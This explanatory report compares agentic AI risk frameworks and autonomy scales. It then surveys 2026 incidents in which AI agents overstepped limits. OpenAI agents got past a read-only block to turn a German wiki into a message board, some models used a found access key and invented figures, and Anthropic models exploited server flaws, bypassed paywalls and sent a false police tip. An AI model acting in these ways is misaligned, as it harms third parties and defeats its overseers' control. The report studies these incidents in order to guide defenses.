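The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, also abbreviated ARC, comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It separates baseline risks, which apply to every agentic system, from those that come with a particular capability. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) provides a draft register of 46 risks and recommends controls for each.

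They associate two risks with internet and search access. A website may be wrong, out of date or biased, and someone may plant hidden instructions for a system to follow, which is called prompt injection. Their suggested defenses include filtering web text before it enters the prompt and using a search service's structured results instead of scraping whole pages.

Organizations score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then focus on those above a threshold they choose. Khoo and colleagues apply this method to a hypothetical product called Researcher, which plans a research project, searches the web and writes a report. They set the threshold at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection and unreliable websites both score 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, so both need controls. They count 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and require 17 controls.

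Researcher resembles the "deep research" products that Liu and colleagues give as an example of autonomous agents, their highest-scoring type. They give that type an autonomy level of 5 and a total score of 28, although they based the score on other examples, such as agents that run business operations. Khoo and colleagues are much less worried about Researcher acting against its users' wishes. They score poor alignment of its model at 2 for impact, because a person reads and checks the report, and 1 for likelihood, because the task is narrow. The two groups emphasize different features of a deep research agent, which directs its own work for long periods but produces a document for someone to read.

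Taking away the hospital assistant's web access would remove both search risks, but not every route for prompt injection. The register has a separate entry for instructions hidden in files, and staff could load such a file into a fixed store by mistake. Restricting who can change the store helps. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of poisoned memory at only 1 for Researcher, partly because only an authorized owner can update it.

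The second example, Vibe Coder, can also run code and manage files and computers. The number of applicable risks rises from 38 to 48, and the number needing controls from 10 to 25. Some of the second increase comes from a stricter company policy, which lowers the likelihood threshold from 4 to 3, so we can't attribute all of it to the new abilities.

### Scales of autonomy

Other researchers rank systems by how much people leave to them. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use five levels based on how much of a program the model controls:

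1. **Simple processor:** the program displays the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next.
2. **Router:** the model chooses between paths that people have written.
3. **Tool call:** the model chooses a function and the inputs to give it.
4. **Multi-step agent:** the model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it.

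On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, a hospital assistant that always retrieves five passages and displays one answer is a simple processor. If the generator can control whether to keep searching the same frozen guidelines, the assistant becomes a multi-step agent, three levels higher. It ranks higher even though it still can't change anything outside itself, because the scale measures control over the program. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that some risks, such as inaccuracy, come from the underlying model and are present even at the lowest level.

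TrustX takes its autonomy levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which ranks agents by the user's role. In its main example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the model, tools and request are the same at all five levels. At level 1, the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports while the user runs the project. At level 5, the agent plans the research, downloads data, writes code and delivers a report, and the user can only watch or switch it off. Liu and colleagues put knowledge assistants at levels 1 to 2.

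Autonomy on this scale is separate from what an agent's tools let it do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could work unsupervised all day and be highly autonomous, yet have almost no power to cause harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions open to it. It also separates permission to read from permission to write, and internal systems from external ones, but still gives searching the web as an example of taking action.

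The scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fits a retrieval-only system best. Lassiter and Bent describe the lowest of its four levels as "no-action autonomy", in which the system makes recommendations and only a person decides whether to act on them. This is close to the fourth condition. Their survey also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues, which includes an AI "consultant" that plays a substantial role only when someone calls on it. Morris and colleagues associate that level with targeted manipulation, so an assistant with little autonomy may still pose a danger by influencing people through its answers.

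### The European Union's definition

Under European law, the first question is whether a program is an AI system at all. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude ordinary database software that only sorts or filters records by fixed rules. Their example is a search for every customer who bought a certain product in the past month.

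The exclusion applies only if no learning, reasoning or modeling took place at any stage, including development. A keyword search through a set of guidelines would probably be excluded, but a retriever that uses embeddings probably wouldn't be, even if it copied passages word for word, because a machine-learning model produces the embeddings. BASEBALL, a program from 1961, might still count as an AI system because the guidelines include older language programs based on grammar and logic.

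A RAG assistant clearly falls within the definition. The guidelines use a company assistant that answers questions about a set of documents to explain an AI system's objectives. The definition requires some autonomy, but a program has enough if it responds to a person's typed input with an output that nobody specified exactly. Learning after deployment is optional. A system could therefore meet all four conditions for being retrieval-only and still be "autonomous" in the legal sense.

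The guidelines distinguish recommendations that a person evaluates from those that software applies automatically, which they count as decisions. The hospital assistant's suggested doses would become decisions if the pharmacy's computer began carrying them out automatically.

In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticizes other exclusions. For example, it objects to the Commission's suggestion that many years of established use may indicate that an optimization method is only basic data processing, arguing that a method's age should be irrelevant. This criticism doesn't affect the database example, because that example depends on how the software works.

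The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Meeting the definition of an AI system is also little indication of how dangerous an assistant is, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

### Whether the scores predict harm

The TrustX and GovTech ratings are structured expert judgments about risks to organizations and their users. Nobody has shown that systems with higher scores cause more harm. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrations of typical deployments and acknowledge that different people may score the same system differently. Khoo and colleagues say their framework has not been empirically evaluated.

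Some published examples show how much risk classifications depend on the rater. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute payments and purchases, but give them a 1 for action authority, where the rubric calls for a 3. Correcting this would raise the total from 15 to 17 and the tier from medium to high. They also use a question-and-answer agent as an example of both a knowledge assistant, which they rate medium risk, and a decision support system, which they rate high risk. Khoo and colleagues include unsanitized inputs among the ten risks relevant to Researcher, but mark that risk as not relevant in their detailed assessment.

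*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a more direct test for one part of the problem. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and testers then gradually involve a user until it reaches a chosen success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. The result would depend heavily on the tasks, however. If they were all questions about guidelines, a good hospital assistant might need no help and be rated fully autonomous, even though it can only answer questions.

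To test the risk scores properly, researchers would first have several people rate the same systems independently and check how often they agreed. They could then record incidents for a year or more and compare the rates across tiers, adjusting for how many people used each system. They would also need to account for each system's controls, since a closely supervised high-risk system might have fewer accidents than a poorly supervised low-risk one. To assess autonomous risk, they would need to count unauthorized actions separately from privacy leaks and wrong answers. Otherwise, the scores could predict incidents well just because systems with sensitive data leak more of it.

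## Incidents with systems meant only to retrieve

Good incident records would help to test those scores, but companies and journalists have mostly published individual cases. In several cases from 2026, agents that developers meant only to look things up also wrote to other people's websites. All of these agents could reach the live internet, so none was retrieval-only. The cases still matter for a product with a fixed store, because they show how a read-only restriction can fail and how a system without built-in memory can store information elsewhere.

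### Bing Chat in 2023

An early and mostly harmless example dates from February 2023, when Microsoft began public testing of Bing Chat, a search assistant based on an OpenAI model. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got it to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked the assistant what it knew about him, it searched the web, found his posts and described him as a potential threat to its integrity and confidentiality.

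Bing Chat had no memory of the first conversation and could learn about it only because a person had published the details where its search could find them. Byrnes had imagined something similar in 2019, when he asked what an oracle would do if it read news about itself. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five questions each, but the published ones stayed on the web. People did all the writing in this case, but three years later agents did it themselves.

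### The wiki incident

On September 4, 2026, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German wiki, into a message board. The wiki, a website that visitors can edit, was a 25-year-old site for programmers and had received about 20 edits in the past decade. The evidence came from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report on collusion.wiki by Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and three other researchers, who had been searching the internet for unauthorized activity by AI agents.

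Each agent had the harmless task of looking up the answers to a series of questions, usually five, about subjects such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of 43 and a half minutes when it could search the web but didn't know the next question. After that, it had about 65 seconds per question.

An agent that knew the second question before the break would have nearly 45 minutes to work on it instead of 65 seconds. Many agents also received questions that others had already answered, so a note from another agent could contain the answer.

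The researchers believe OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet without writing to it. That restriction did not hold.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| May 24 | Agents first succeed in editing DseWiki, and begin posting lists of useful links |
| June 16 | Activity jumps, and agents start writing to each other |
| June 21 | Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI first view the wiki |
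| June 22 | Agents abruptly stop editing, except on July 1 and 2 |
| September 4 | The researchers publish their report |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The site received about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16. Agents asked for answers, pooled their results, told each other how to get around restrictions and stored part of a large data set on American colleges. When the administrator began deleting pages, the agents made backup copies. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that for five days the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time.

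The known damage was small. The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Some agents also tried to tamper with the site itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed that description. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman judged the wider pattern of messages closer to spam than hacking.

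### Who ran the agents, and how many there were

About half of the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but this is weak evidence because anyone can pick a name. The site's records are more convincing. The researchers attribute roughly 17,000 DseWiki edits to agents, and 98.5% of these came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. The tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages had usually visited the edited page within minutes of the edit.

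An outside customer running OpenAI's models on Azure could have left the same traces, although few would pay to run thousands of agents for six weeks. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses, one day before the editing stopped, also pointed to the company. OpenAI settled the matter on September 5 with a statement, printed in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that refers to "our agents" and says they wrote to several internet sites.

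The statement left out how many agents took part and what the tasks were for. The collusion.wiki researchers can't tell whether OpenAI was training or testing the agents, because they saw only what the agents posted. The reasoning the agents wrote as they worked is on OpenAI's computers.

Counts of the activity also vary. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. TechSpot found 14,666 edits and 3,103 agent names in the researchers' published data set, while the researchers' report refers to about 18,000 posts and more than 3,700 names. No total is complete, because the sites didn't keep every short edit and some deleted pages can't be recovered.

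By September 9, six individuals or groups had each found traces of agents on more than ten sites besides DseWiki, according to Satter and Seetharaman. One investigator counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. Many of the investigators had searched for text or usernames that also appeared on DseWiki, a method that works well for finding the same agents but would miss unrelated ones. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of the volunteers' finds consisted of a handful of posts, that much of the material had no independent confirmation, and that the volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company.

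### The four conditions applied to the wiki incident

The agents clearly failed two of the conditions, because they searched the live web instead of a fixed store and could do much more than show an answer to a person. According to collusion.wiki, they had a command line, could install software and were permitted to edit files in their working environment. They were multi-step agents with a rule that they could only read from the internet. The case is therefore no evidence that a hospital assistant with a fixed offline store would pose autonomous risks, since it would have nowhere to post a message.

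The incident shows that a system permitted only to read may still be able to write. OpenAI had blocked writing and wrongly expected the block to work. The agents needed only one weak point somewhere on the internet, and once one agent had found it, the others could read about it. A hospital that gives its assistant "read-only" web access should test whether the access really is read-only, preferably with a model at least as capable as the one it plans to use.

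The third condition is less straightforward. Each agent worked through its own series of questions, and a designer might have assumed that nothing would pass from one run to the next. But the agents' store was the web, and each post to the wiki added to it, so information carried over between runs.

A later agent could find an earlier post and use it to answer the same question better. *Memento*'s case bank works in much the same way, except that its developers built it on purpose. A writable public page can therefore serve as a shared memory for systems designed without one.

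It is unclear whether this amounted to self-improvement. Copied answers raise an agent's score on repeated questions without making it better at research. Shared methods could also help with new questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the scores of agents that used the wiki with those of agents that didn't. The memory experiments included that comparison, so they are better evidence of learning than the wiki incident, despite the incident's size.

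Whether the second condition was met depends on what the tasks were for. If OpenAI was only testing the agents, their parameters probably stayed the same. If it was training them, agents that copied answers from the wiki could have earned higher rewards, and training would then have made later versions more likely to look for such notes.

A frozen copy of the web would have prevented most of this, but the date of the copy matters. A copy from May 1 would have held none of the DseWiki messages, while one from June 20 could have held thousands. Agents reading the later copy could have used the answers in them but not added more. Freezing a store stops a system from writing to it but doesn't remove what other systems wrote earlier. The risk of storing such messages is small for a hospital that loads guidelines directly from their publishers, and larger if staff also copy in pages from public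 wikis or forums.

### Other lookup tasks that ended in writing

OpenAI published six more cases on September 16. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one in which a user asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes larger than five million square meters. The model worked out the correct list by running code, but its instructions required a citation from the web. It uploaded its own file to the internet without asking so it could cite the file.

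The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates this case to October 2025. It resembles a risk Nakano and colleagues warned about in 2021, that a model able to write to the web might create a source for its own answer. The lake list was correct, so the user was misled only about where it came from. If the list had been wrong, the created source would have made the error look well supported. A retrieval-only assistant can't create a source this way because it can cite only what people have put in its store, but it can still misquote a real passage.

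In another case, a model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found someone's access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. Finding and using the key required a network, but any generator can invent figures without one, as the oral cancer study found.

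Two of the six cases are relevant to memory. Models in separate training runs left messages for each other in one of OpenAI's internal software repositories while they looked for missing files. So a system may not need the public internet to pass messages between runs, if the runs share any place where they can write. In a hospital, that might be a shared folder, or a log of old answers that somebody later adds to the search index.

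In the other case, an agent wrote summaries of its work when the work became too long for the model to read at once. The model, which was unreleased, added unrelated instructions to 27 of these summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal limits. The summaries were a legitimate part of the design, and the model read them when it resumed work. A hospital assistant that summarized long conversations this way would also have a small writable memory, even if its supplier described the feature as a way to save space.

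According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, announced on October 5 that agents it believes OpenAI ran had made unapproved edits to its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Almost all the edits were tests, and general readers would not have seen them, so there is no evidence here that the agents planted false information in Wikipedia articles.

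### Anthropic's October report

Four days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar problems with the company's own models. It groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

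Some of these actions look like mistakes. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model filled in a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

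In the most widely reported case, Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, it sent the police a tip written as if from a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

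Other cases look more deliberate. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation. Mythos 5 twice accessed public data that was normally available only for a fee. In each case, the people who set the task wanted information, and the model took unauthorized steps to get it when it could have reported that it was unable to finish.

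Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, access will stay off until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. It is also fixing or removing training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools.

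Taking a test offline is a stronger measure than forbidding more actions, because it doesn't depend on the model obeying or on anyone foreseeing what it might do. The police tip shows why foresight is a weak defense. Anthropic also built tools that detect and block unsafe actions, and when it tried them on the reported cases, they stopped every one. That is a minimum requirement, since the company already knew about those cases, and it is little evidence of how the tools would handle a workaround nobody has seen.

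A test meant to be offline may still have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Anthropic's first search for affected tests missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including one of the four incidents.

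In this incident, a leading AI company and its testing partner got a basic fact about a network connection wrong. That weakens the argument that a hospital can rely on its system's restrictions because they are easy to check, although they are still easier to check than a model's intentions. Hospital staff should try to reach the internet from the computer that runs the assistant, and try again after every update, rather than rely on a diagram of how the system should be connected.

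### What incident reports leave out

A single incident can prove that something is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing the number of runs in which it could have happened. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its six cases don't reflect how often its models misbehave. OpenAI also prioritizes cases that reveal new mechanisms or challenge assumptions, so routine failures may never appear.

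Anthropic's September assessment comes closest to providing a denominator for an incident rate. After the first search missed an incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing 4 by 481 million gives about one in 120 million, but that rate would be misleading because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and all four incidents came from security tests built by one partner. The search also provides little information about milder incidents, such as those Anthropic reported a month later.

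Developers can see far more than outsiders, but they also decide what to publish. OpenAI's staff appear to have found the wiki by June 21, 75 days before the researchers made it public. OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already disclosed. A spokesperson said the incident was unrelated to the July breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and so didn't belong in the report on that breach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls this a cover-up, partly because OpenAI also left the incident out of an August 31 reply to questions from Congress.

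The outside researchers had no reason to protect OpenAI, and they published their data so that others could check it. But they could find only what agents had left in public, and they had to guess at the agents' instructions. The wiki incident is unusually well established because the researchers' evidence and OpenAI's account agree on the main point. The researchers had the posts and the server records, and OpenAI accepted responsibility even though it had strong reasons to deny it.

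Delays also occur when no one has decided to withhold information. Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Trump administration officials said on the day Anthropic published its report that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. This requirement should bring more cases to light, but only those that a company has noticed.

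Incident databases can add errors. The OECD's monitor, which has AI-generated summaries of news reports, contains at least three entries that cover the wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, two years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face, which the researchers attribute to a different group of agents. Anyone who counted entries would mistake this one incident for three, spread over three years.

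### Incidents under all four conditions

None of these disclosures, research reports or news stories describes an autonomous incident involving a system that met all four conditions. Every system that took an unauthorized action had a live connection, could write to a shared location or could operate other software.

This absence is expected from the definitions, but it is weak evidence that no such incident has happened, because nobody in these cases was looking for one. Anthropic's large search began by selecting transcripts with signs of internet access, which would exclude a fixed offline assistant. The outside researchers looked for messages on public websites, where such an assistant could not post.

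An incident under all four conditions would also look different, because the system could not act directly and would have to influence the person reading its answers. The record would show a doctor making a poor decision after reading bad advice, and the hospital would probably file that as a wrong answer. Investigators couldn't distinguish one such case from an ordinary mistake, so they would need to check hundreds of saved answers against the passages they cite to see whether the errors kept pushing doctors in the same direction.
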